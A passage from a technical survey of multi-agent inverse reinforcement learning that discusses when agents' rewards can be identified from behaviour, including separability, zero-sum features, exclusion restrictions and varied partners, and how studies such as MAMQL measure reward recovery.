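Separability is a strong assumption because under it the immediate reward never gives an agent a reason to match its partner's action. The one-choice gem game violates this assumption. The agent earns 5 more from purple than from its own colour if the partner also goes for purple, and 1 less if the partner doesn't. An analyst who assumed separability and observed the agent with a partner who goes for purple 20% of the time would infer that purple has a constant advantage of 0.2, and would predict that the agent goes for purple 55% of the time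 with any partner. But if the partner goes for purple 60% of the time, the agent actually does so 93% of the time.

### Zero-sum games with known features

In a zero-sum game, one payoff table describes both players' rewards, so both players' choices constrain it. These choices give only m + n − 2 equations, too few to determine every entry of an m × n table. Liao and colleagues therefore also assume that the payoff is a weighted sum of d known features. Each equation compares an action with a baseline action, and its coefficients are the differences between the two actions' features, averaged over the opponent's policy. The weights are unique if and only if the matrix of these coefficients has rank d.

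One of the uses Liao and colleagues propose is cybersecurity. Suppose an attacker picks one of two servers while a defender protects one of them. Breaching an unprotected server is worth v₁ or v₂ to the attacker and costs the defender the same amount, and attacking a protected one is worth nothing. If the attacker picks server 1 with probability p and the defender protects it with probability g, then at temperature 1

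(1 − g)v₁ − g v₂ = log(p / (1 − p))

p v₁ − (1 − p)v₂ = log(g / (1 − g)).

If the servers are worth 3 and 1, the attacker picks server 1 with probability 0.51, the defender protects it with probability 0.74, and the equations recover both values. But if the servers are equally valuable, both players choose at random and each equation reduces to v₁ = v₂, so the analyst can't tell whether each server is worth 1 or 100. The rank condition depends on how the players play, so the analyst can't guarantee it by choosing features in advance.

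The zero-sum assumption can also be wrong without this being visible in the data. Suppose the attacker gains 3 from breaching server 1 and 1 from breaching server 2, but the defender loses 3 either way. The attacker then picks server 1 60% of the time, and the defender protects it 65% of the time. Solving the same equations gives values of 0.92 and −0.13, which suggests that the attacker would rather not breach server 2. These two equations can always be solved for the two values, so the fit doesn't reveal the error.

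Liao and colleagues tested cases where the rank condition holds and where it fails. In the case where it holds, the players had four and six actions and there were two features. As the sample grew from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the error in the estimated payoffs fell roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the sample size. In the case where it fails, both players had six actions and there were six features. Ten equations are enough in number to determine six feature weights, so the condition failed because of how the features varied under the players' policies. The estimated payoffs did not converge to the true ones, but the equilibrium they implied converged to the true equilibrium.

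When the rank condition fails, Liao and colleagues report a set of weights of limited size. They widen this set to allow for sampling error, so it shrinks only as far as the feasible set as the sample grows. They also suggest choosing the solution with the smallest norm, which brings back a penalty.

For Markov games with a fixed number of steps, the paper assumes that the action-values at each step are also linear in the features. The rank condition then determines the action-values, and subtracting the discounted expected value at the next step from them gives the reward. It is enough for the condition to hold at the current step and the next, because the formula uses no later action-values, but the paper requires it at every later step too.

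This assumption removes the freedom to choose a value function, but it also rules out features that depend only on the state. Such features drop out when the analyst compares actions, and the rank condition then fails. One example is "being in a strong position", which would seem necessary in many competitive games.

In their test with four states, five actions per player and six steps, the rewards were much harder to recover than the policies. Increasing the sample from 10,000 to 100,000 cut the average policy error from 0.0071 to 0.0024, roughly an inverse square-root rate, but cut the reward error only from 2.46 to 1.44.

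### Payoffs that ignore rivals' circumstances

Economists rarely assume that firms play zero-sum games. They more often use exclusion restrictions, under which some variable affects one firm's payoff but not another's. In Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler's model, each firm has its own state, such as whether it was active last period. They assume that a firm's payoff doesn't depend on its rivals' states, although it may depend on their current actions. They also assume that the analyst knows the payoff of one action, such as staying out of the market, whatever the rivals do. This second assumption extends the anchor action from the single-agent case to games.

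The table counts one firm's payoffs when every firm has two actions and two possible states.

| | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown payoffs | 16 | 1,024 |
| After the first restriction | 8 | 64 |
| After both restrictions | 4 | 32 |
| Equations from behaviour | 4 | 32 |

Together, the two restrictions close the gap between the number of equations and the number of unknowns, which otherwise grows exponentially with the number of firms. In general, there are at least as many equations as unknowns if each firm has at least as many possible states as actions. The equations also have to be independent.

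The first restriction works because a rival's state changes what the rival does without changing what the firm earns from any combination of actions. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2015) use this to prove identification in *Identification and Efficient Semiparametric Estimation of a Dynamic Discrete Game*. The analyst first uses the anchor action to recover the marginal payoffs, just as for a single agent's rewards. The analyst then holds the firm's state fixed and regresses the marginal payoff on the probabilities of the rivals' actions as the rivals' states vary. The coefficients are the firm's payoffs against each combination of rival actions.

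The regression works only if the rivals' states produce as many linearly independent policies as there are combinations of rival actions. An analyst can check this condition in the data because it depends only on observed choice probabilities.

For example, suppose two chains decide whether to open a shop in each of many towns. The second chain opens in 30% of the towns far from its warehouse and in 80% of those nearby. The first chain opens in 75% of the far towns and 40% of the near ones, so its log-odds of opening are 1.1 and −0.4. If staying out pays nothing, its payoffs from opening alone (x) and alongside the rival (y) satisfy

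0.7x + 0.3y = 1.1 and 0.2x + 0.8y = −0.4,

which gives x = 2 and y = −1. Bajari and colleagues mention studies of store entry that treat a rival's distance to its distribution centre in this way.

The restriction fails if the warehouse affects the first chain directly. Suppose the rival charges less near its warehouse, so that the first chain's payoff from competing there is −1.5 instead of −1. The first chain would open in only 31% of the near towns, and the analyst would infer payoffs of 2.24 and −1.56, so competition would seem worse than it is in any town.

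The anchor can also be wrong, because the payoff from staying out may depend on the rival. If the first chain has a shop in the next town that loses 1 when the rival opens, its choices show only that competing pays the same as staying out, so an analyst who assumed that staying out pays nothing would put the payoff from competing at 0 instead of −1.

Both restrictions hold in the true model of the duopoly described earlier, in which two payoff functions led to the same behaviour but opposite responses to a higher entry cost. The alternative model breaks the first restriction, because a firm's payoff when both firms are active depends on whether its rival was active before. The rivals' policies also vary enough for an analyst who imposed the restrictions, and knew what an inactive firm receives, to recover the true payoffs. If a firm was inactive last period, its rival is active with probability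 0.576 or 0.842, depending on whether the rival was active last period. If the firm was active, the probabilities are 0.305 and 0.595. But with four equations and four unknowns, the analyst could not use the data to test the restrictions. If the alternative model were true, the same analyst would report the same payoffs and predict the wrong response to the higher entry cost.

Economists have used these methods on real markets. Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler's *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games* (2003), an earlier version of their work, estimated an entry game from twenty years of quarterly data on pubs, bakeries and other small businesses in two Austrian towns, then simulated a tax on new entrants. *Estimating Static Models of Strategic Interaction* (Bajari, Hong and colleagues, 2006) studied stock analysts' recommendations and found that strategic motives seemed to influence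 them.

The firms in such data may both respond to a common factor that they can see and the analyst can't, such as a new railway station. Both then enter the same towns, and each may appear to benefit from the other's presence. *Identification of games of incomplete information with multiple equilibria and unobserved heterogeneity* (Aguirregabiria and Mira, 2019) gives conditions under which an analyst can still recover the payoffs, including an exclusion restriction and the independence of the firms' private information.

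### The same agent with different partners

Variation in partners' policies can also come from watching the same agent with different partners. In the gem game, suppose the agent plays with one partner who goes for purple 20% of the time and another who does so 60% of the time. Write r₁ for the reward for going for purple together and r₀ for going alone. If the analyst knows the marginal rewards, which are 1.2 and 3.6, then

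0.2r₁ + 0.8r₀ = 1.2

0.6r₁ + 0.4r₀ = 3.6.

The only solution is r₁ = 6 and r₀ = 0. All the other candidates that the penalties chose between are gone.

The same method works for any number of agents. For one state and one of the agent's own actions, the unknowns are the agent's rewards against each of the |A|^(n−1) combinations of the others' actions. Each set of partner policies adds an equation whose coefficients are the probabilities of those combinations. The equations have exactly one solution if |A|^(n−1) of these sets are linearly independent, and infinitely many if fewer are. Gems has five actions, so it requires five different partners. The four-car intersection requires 27 combinations of driving styles, which could come from three styles for each of the other three drivers.

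In practice the analyst observes the agent's choices rather than its marginal rewards. The agent goes for purple 55% of the time with the first partner and 93% with the second, so its log-odds are 0.2 and 2.6. Solving the equations with these log-odds on the right-hand side shows that purple is worth 5 more than the agent's own colour if the partner goes for purple, and 1 less otherwise. So even in a game with a single choice, behaviour determines only the differences in reward between the agent's own actions. The true agent earns 6 from purple if the partner goes for purple and 0 otherwise, and always earns 1 from its own colour. An agent that always earns 0 from purple, and earns −5 from its own colour if the partner goes for purple and 1 otherwise, would make the same choices with every partner.

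These differences are all we need to predict the agent's choices with a new partner in the same one-choice game. With a partner who goes for purple 90% of the time, the agent will choose it too 99% of the time. The differences don't show whether the agent is better off with that partner. The first agent's expected soft value would be 5.4, and the second's would be 0.01.

In games with several states, the analyst also has to deal with potential shaping, which changing partners doesn't remove when the joint reward is unrestricted. An anchor action removes it. Liu and Lin show that without one, if there are M states and B combinations of rival actions, identifying the payoffs up to a constant takes two sets of transition probabilities and at least (MB − 1)/(M − 1) rival policies, rounded up. If there are at least as many states as combinations, this is B + 1 policies, one more than when the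 marginal rewards are known. The intersection would need 28 rival policies.

Restrictions on the reward lower the number of rival policies required. Suppose the other three cars' effects on the reward add up, though each effect may depend on the agent's own action. This assumption is weaker than Freihaut and Ramponi's separability. It reduces the unknowns for each state and own action from 27 to 7, and the required number of rival policies from 28 to 8. One set of transition probabilities may then also be enough.

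### Partners who are too similar

Liu and Lin stress that meeting the rank condition doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. Partners who go for purple with probabilities 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 can meet it while revealing almost nothing. In the gem game, an error of 0.1 in the difference between the two log-odds changes the estimated effect of the partner's action by 0.25 if the partners' probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6, but by 10 if they are 0.20 and 0.21.

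If the partners are ten times more similar, the analyst needs about a hundred times as much data to reach the same precision. If the reward depends on two partners jointly, the analyst needs ten thousand times as much. Suppose a driver minds only if the red car and the blue car both fail to slow down. To distinguish this from minding each car's failure separately, the analyst has to see both cars' habits vary, and the informative part of the data is the product of two small differences. Liu and Lin prove that observing more environments with different transition probabilities can't make up for partners who are too alike.

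Their airline data illustrate the problem. They divided routes into states in five ways, and in three of these, Southwest's behaviour varied no more than sampling noise would explain. In their main version, even the most precisely estimated effect of Southwest's presence on American's payoff had an interval 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while American's observed behaviour spanned only 8.9 units. Narrowing the interval to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much information.

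### Agents who care about each other

In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) use demonstrations with different partners and assume an additive reward. Each agent has an intrinsic reward that depends on the state and its own action. Its full reward is this intrinsic reward plus λ times the average intrinsic reward of the other agents, where λ is its altruism level. At λ = 1 the agent cares about the others' average as much as its own intrinsic reward, at 0 it ignores them, and at −1 it wants to harm them.

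A selfish agent's reward is then the same with any partners, so each group acts as a new environment with its own transition probabilities. The rank condition for two environments applies directly, and two groups can determine the reward up to a constant. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if every agent appears in two groups that satisfy the rank condition, the analyst can also recover all the altruism levels. For groups of a given size, one extra agent and three groups may be enough. The theorem needs an exception for an agent whose partners all have constant intrinsic rewards, because adding a constant to the agent's reward does not change its behaviour.

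They tested this in a version of Overcooked with three slightly antisocial chefs, two of whom work at a time. With 1,000 demonstrations from one pair, the error in the intrinsic rewards was 0.225, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. With 1,000 demonstrations spread across all three pairs, that error fell to 0.016, and the error in the altruism levels fell from 0.076 to 0.008.

The method assumes that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone. A chef who helps friends and obstructs rivals doesn't fit this model. Villin and Dimitrakakis argue that an agent's intrinsic reward need not depend on other agents' actions, because the state can include any interaction. For the purple gems, the state would have to record where both agents ended up, and the reward would arrive one step later. In a game with only one choice, altruism cannot affect behaviour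 under this model.

Any method that compares an agent's behaviour with different partners assumes that the agent's reward stays the same and that the agent knows how each partner behaves. Suppose the agent in the gem game hasn't noticed that its new partner goes for purple 60% of the time, and still expects 20%. It will go for purple 55% of the time with both partners. The analyst would conclude that purple is worth 0.2 more than the agent's own colour whatever the partner does, and would miss the value of cooperation completely.

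### When the data can reject an assumption

An analyst can test a restriction if it leaves more independent equations than unknowns. Liao and colleagues' first experiment had eight equations for two weights, leaving six to check the zero-sum assumption and the choice of features. With two firms that have three possible states each, Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler's restrictions leave six payoffs to find from nine equations. If no set of payoffs satisfies all nine, even allowing for sampling error, something in the model is wrong. The test doesn't identify the error, because an incorrect temperature or mistaken beliefs could produce the same conflict as a false restriction.

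This kind of test doesn't apply to a penalty. With the first gem partner alone, minimising the plain sum of squares gave rewards of 0.35 for going for purple together and 1.41 for going alone. These imply a marginal reward of 0.78 with the second partner, but the true value is 3.6. The mismatch refutes the two rewards but not the penalty that selected them. Applied to both partners' equations, the same penalty selects 6 and 0, the only rewards that satisfy both.

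Failing to reject a restriction is weak evidence for it when the partners behave alike. Separability implies that the agent in the gem game goes for purple equally often with every partner. If separability is false and the partners go for purple 20% and 60% of the time, the agent's choices differ enough that about ten observations with each partner would normally show that it is false. If the partners go for purple 20% and 21% of the time, it would take about 9,000.

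## What the experiments show about reward recovery

Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL in simulation, where they could compare the learned rewards with the true ones. In each of three environments, they fitted MAMQL and several baselines to demonstrations from trained experts and ran the resulting policies for 1,000 test episodes. The table gives the average returns for the expert, MAMQL and the version of IQ-Learn with a joint critic. The last column repeats how much of one agent's reward table in each state cannot be determined from behaviour.

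| Environment | Expert | MAMQL | Joint critic | Undetermined dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gems | 14.42 | 13.05 | 11.45 | 21 of 25 |
| Overcooked | 24.3 | 13.23 | 8.48 | 31 of 36 |
| Intersection | 1.72 | 1.71 | 0.31 | 79 of 81 |

Haynam and colleagues also report faster convergence than the baselines, and gains in return, sample efficiency and reward recovery that are often more than two- to fivefold. The gains in return and speed are good evidence that the marginalised critic helps with imitation, but weak evidence about the agents' rewards.

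### Good returns without a good reward

A high return requires only a good policy, and MAMQL's policies don't depend on the joint reward it learns. Replacing the reward network's weights with random numbers after training would not change any return in the table. MAMQL came closest to the expert at the intersection, where behaviour determines the smallest share of the reward.

In Overcooked, MAMQL earned only 54% of the expert's return, so its learned policies must differ from the expert's. MAMQL fits the joint reward to averages over those policies, so even the part of the reward that behaviour could determine is probably wrong in Overcooked.

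Returns are also an awkward measure in games because different equilibria can have different values. Freihaut and Ramponi instead propose the Nash imitation gap, which is the most any agent could gain, under the true rewards, by changing its own policy while the others keep their learned policies. The gap is zero exactly when the learned policies form a Nash equilibrium of the true game.

A badly wrong reward can still have a gap of zero. Suppose both agents in the one-choice gem game have the true cooperative reward, but an analyst infers that purple is always worth 1.2 and the agent's own colour 1. Agents maximising these inferred rewards would both go for purple. This is an equilibrium of the true game, so the gap is zero even though the inferred rewards don't reflect cooperation at all.

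### What a small squared error can hide

Haynam and colleagues also compared the learned and true rewards directly, and report mean squared errors 3 to 300 times lower than the baselines'. This evidence is more relevant, but its interpretation depends on which joint actions are included in the average. An average over actual play gives little weight to the partner's rare actions, where the reward is hardest to learn.

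The next table shows the results of using one rule, the smallest plain squares, in the gem game with two training partners. The true reward for going for purple is 0 if the partner stays off and 6 if it steps on. The error and correlation cover all the agent's choices, weighted by how often each joint action occurs.

| | Partner steps on 20% of the time | Partner steps on 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
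| Learned reward, partner stays off | 1.41 | 0.31 |
| Learned reward, partner steps on | 0.35 | 5.98 |
| Mean squared error | 4.4 | 0.006 |
| Correlation with the true reward | −0.76 | above 0.99 |
| Predicted chance of going for purple with a partner who steps on 5% of the time (true value 33%) | 56% | 62% |

The error is about 800 times smaller with the more predictable partner, but the critic leaves two dimensions of the reward undetermined in both cases. The rule succeeds in the right-hand column because it gives the largest reward to the partner's most common action, which happens to be the one the agent values. With a new partner who rarely steps on a gem, the reward that scored nearly perfectly predicts worse than the other.

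Squared error also penalises differences in reward that don't affect behaviour. Suppose a soup delivery in Overcooked gives a reward of 10 and happens in one step out of 50, and all other steps give zero. A learned reward of zero everywhere then has a mean squared error of 2. A learned reward that is correct except for an added constant of 10 has an error of 100, although it would produce the expert's behaviour in episodes of fixed length. Part of MAMQL's advantage could therefore come from learning rewards of roughly the right size and zero point. A regulariser that favours small rewards encourages this when most true rewards are zero.

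Experts trained by reinforcement learning make the scale harder to interpret. Suppose an expert chooses among five actions, picking one at random 5% of the time and otherwise taking its highest-valued action. It then takes that action 96% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. A soft model at temperature 1 would put that action's value 4.6 above the others, whether the true gap was 0.1 or 100.

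Haynam and colleagues report no comparison of different forms of β(R), so we can't tell how much of the low error comes from the regulariser. They also report no tests with new partners, where rewards that fit the same critic make different predictions.

They note that the demonstrations in each environment may contain different equilibria, which makes recovery harder. Having several equilibria could also make recovery easier if the analyst knew which demonstrations came from which equilibrium. In the stag hunt with rewards of 6, 0 and 3, the hunters choose stag 93% of the time in one equilibrium and 7% in another. An analyst who treats the two separately gets two equations, which show that stag is worth 3 more than hare when the partner hunts stag and 3 less when the partner hunts hare. If the analyst pools the demonstrations in equal parts, each hunter chooses stag half the time, which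 shows only that the two differences sum to zero, not how large they are.

### Distances that ignore harmless changes

Skalse and Abate point out that ordinary distance is misleading for rewards in general. Multiplying a reward by a large number moves it far away without changing how it ranks policies. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

Their alternative is a family of measures called STARC, for "standardised reward comparison". To compare two rewards, a STARC measure first replaces each with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between possible next states without changing its expected value. It then divides each representative by its size to remove differences in scale, and finally measures the distance between the results. In the version that Skalse and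 Abate use most, the standard representative is the one with the smallest Euclidean norm, and the distance runs from 0 to 1. EPIC, an earlier measure from Adam Gleave and colleagues, also removes shaping and scale, but doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities to remove shaping.

Skalse and Abate prove that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Regret here is the true reward lost by switching from one policy to another that the learned reward ranks at least as high, divided by the range of possible returns.

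Both measures were designed for a single agent. In a game, whether they ignore the null space depends on which reward the analyst puts into them.

If the analyst compares rewards after marginalising over the training partners, differences in the null space vanish by definition. For example, in the gem game with the 20% partner, the flat reward of 1.2 for purple and 1 for the agent's own colour has distance 0 from the true reward.

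If the analyst compares joint rewards, treating each combination of actions as one action, the null space counts in full, and the same flat reward is at a STARC distance of 0.54. A small joint distance limits regret whatever the partners do, because the regret bound covers all joint policies. But a large joint distance does not always mean that agents will choose differently. The earlier agent that earns nothing from purple and either −5 or 1 from its own colour makes the same choices as the true agent with every partner, yet its reward is at distance 0.64, further away than the flat reward, which leads to wrong choices with new partners.

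A better measure for predicting behaviour would compute the distance between marginal rewards with each of several partners and report the largest. For the flat reward, the distance is 0 with a partner who goes for purple 20% of the time. It is 1 with a partner who does so 10% of the time, because the true agent prefers its own colour when paired with that partner. For the reward at joint distance 0.64, the distance is 0 with every partner.

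Even this measure would miss some errors, because it ignores scale. When the partner goes for purple 60% of the time, the true agent and the flat one both prefer purple, so the distance between them is 0. But the true agent chooses purple 93% of the time and the flat one 55%. For soft agents, it seems simpler to compare the predicted choice probabilities.

### What other multi-agent experiments measured

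Yu and colleagues trained experts in small simulated worlds and recorded 200 episodes of 50 steps. To measure reward recovery, they calculated the Pearson correlation, across trajectories, between the true return and the reward signal their method had learned. In a task where three agents spread out to cover three landmarks, the correlation was 0.88, against 0.56 for MA-GAIL, an imitation method that doesn't aim to recover rewards. In a task where a speaker guides a listener, the figures were 0.85 and 0.61, and in a competitive chase they averaged 0.69 and 0.45.

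Correlation is unaffected by scale and added constants, which makes it fairer than squared error. But in the gem table it ranges from −0.76 to nearly 1 when only the partner's habits change.

In *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020) could not reproduce these correlations with their own implementation, though they say differences in the code may explain this. They also found that rewards with a low correlation to the truth could still produce expert behaviour. Their method, MA-DAAC, extends Yu and colleagues' approach to up to 16 agents by using a shared critic that learns which other agents to attend to.

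They score a learned reward by training new policies on it from scratch. The score is 0 if the new agents do no better than random ones and 1 if they match the experts' returns. Unlike MAMQL's returns, this score tests the reward itself, and it would detect a reward network full of random numbers. But it doesn't test the null space. If we replace each agent's reward in the gem game with its marginal reward, retrained soft agents choose exactly as the originals did, so the score is still 1.

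Jeon and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In their smaller environments, the rewards that gave the best results in retraining came from classifiers that saw only one agent's observations and actions. These rewards outperformed ones that could depend directly on what the other agents were doing at that moment. The demonstrations also contained little information about such dependence, because the experts always took their most probable action.

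More recent work is split between imitation and inference. *Multi-Agent Imitation by Learning and Sampling from Factorized Soft Q-Function* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) extends IQ-Learn by splitting the team's objective into one part per agent. Li, Ling and colleagues report that it outperforms the baselines on StarCraft battles, simulated robots and other control tasks. Control performance is the right measure for a method presented as imitation.

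For a single agent, *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) evaluates recovered rewards by how well a policy trained on them performs. On two harder tasks, it instead tests whether the reward distinguishes good trajectories from bad ones. In a multi-agent game, either test would need new partners to distinguish between rewards that fit the same critic.

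In *MA-UITD*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explicitly aim for "reward compatibility" rather than identification. A reward is compatible if it makes the demonstrated actions more likely than the alternatives. Their method learns from a fixed set of recordings and, like MAMQL, averages each agent's values over the others' actions. They applied it to animals foraging together and found different rewards for leaders and followers. Nobody knows an animal's true reward, so compatibility may be the most we can check directly, but we can't tell from compatibility which of the compatible rewards the animal has.

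Their assumption that the reward depends only on the state the agents reach narrows the candidates by replacing |A|^n unknowns per state with one. Such a reward is equivalent to a state-only reward up to shaping and scale, so the rank condition for state-only rewards applies, with the transition probabilities averaged over the other agents' policies. However, the reward can capture any value the animals place on acting together only through the states they reach.

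Villin and Dimitrakakis come closest to testing whether a learned reward generalises. They compared their method with MAMQL and with Yu and colleagues' method, and asked whether the inferred rewards could produce behaviour at levels of altruism that no demonstrator had shown. They found that rewards which mix an agent's own interests with its concern for others could produce hostile policies when used to build altruistic agents. Observing several groups made it possible to separate the two. The comparison somewhat favours their method because the simulated agents follow the additive altruism model, which their method assumes and MAMQL does not.

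Direct error is easier to justify in zero-sum games with known features, where the reward can be identifiable. Liao and colleagues and *Blind Inverse Game Theory* both use it in this setting.

### An experiment that would test recovery

A proper test could start with two agents that behave identically in training but have different rewards. In Gems, the first agent would have the true cooperative reward. The second would have that reward averaged over the training partner's actions, so its reward would not depend directly on what the partner does. The same policies are then in equilibrium under both rewards, and the demonstrations follow the same distribution. The experimenter should compute the experts' policies as an exact soft equilibrium at a known temperature, so that any failure comes from the reward rather than a wrong model of the agent.

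No method can be right about both agents from these data alone. In the one-choice version, if the training partner goes for purple 20% of the time and a test partner 5%, then with the test partner the first agent goes for purple 33% of the time and the second agent 55%. No single prediction is within 10 percentage points of both. A method that looks accurate on the first agent but fails on the second has a regulariser that happens to suit the first.

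The experimenter would then add training partners one at a time. MAMQL would need a small change to use a separate critic for each partner and fit one joint reward to all of them. If the experimenter supplies the reward for one action in every state, five sufficiently different partners are enough in Gems. To score each learned reward, the experimenter would fix the policies of partners that never appeared in training, compute the soft best response to them, and compare it with what the real agent does. Copying the agent's policy from training would be a useful baseline for checking whether the learned reward improves predictions.

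The whole procedure should be repeated with different forms of β(R), starting points and optimisers, keeping only the runs that fit the demonstrations equally well. With one training partner, these runs should disagree widely in their predictions for new partners. If the data determine the relevant parts of the reward, the disagreement should shrink towards zero as training partners are added. Measuring this disagreement doesn't require the true reward, so an analyst could make the same check on recordings of people or animals.
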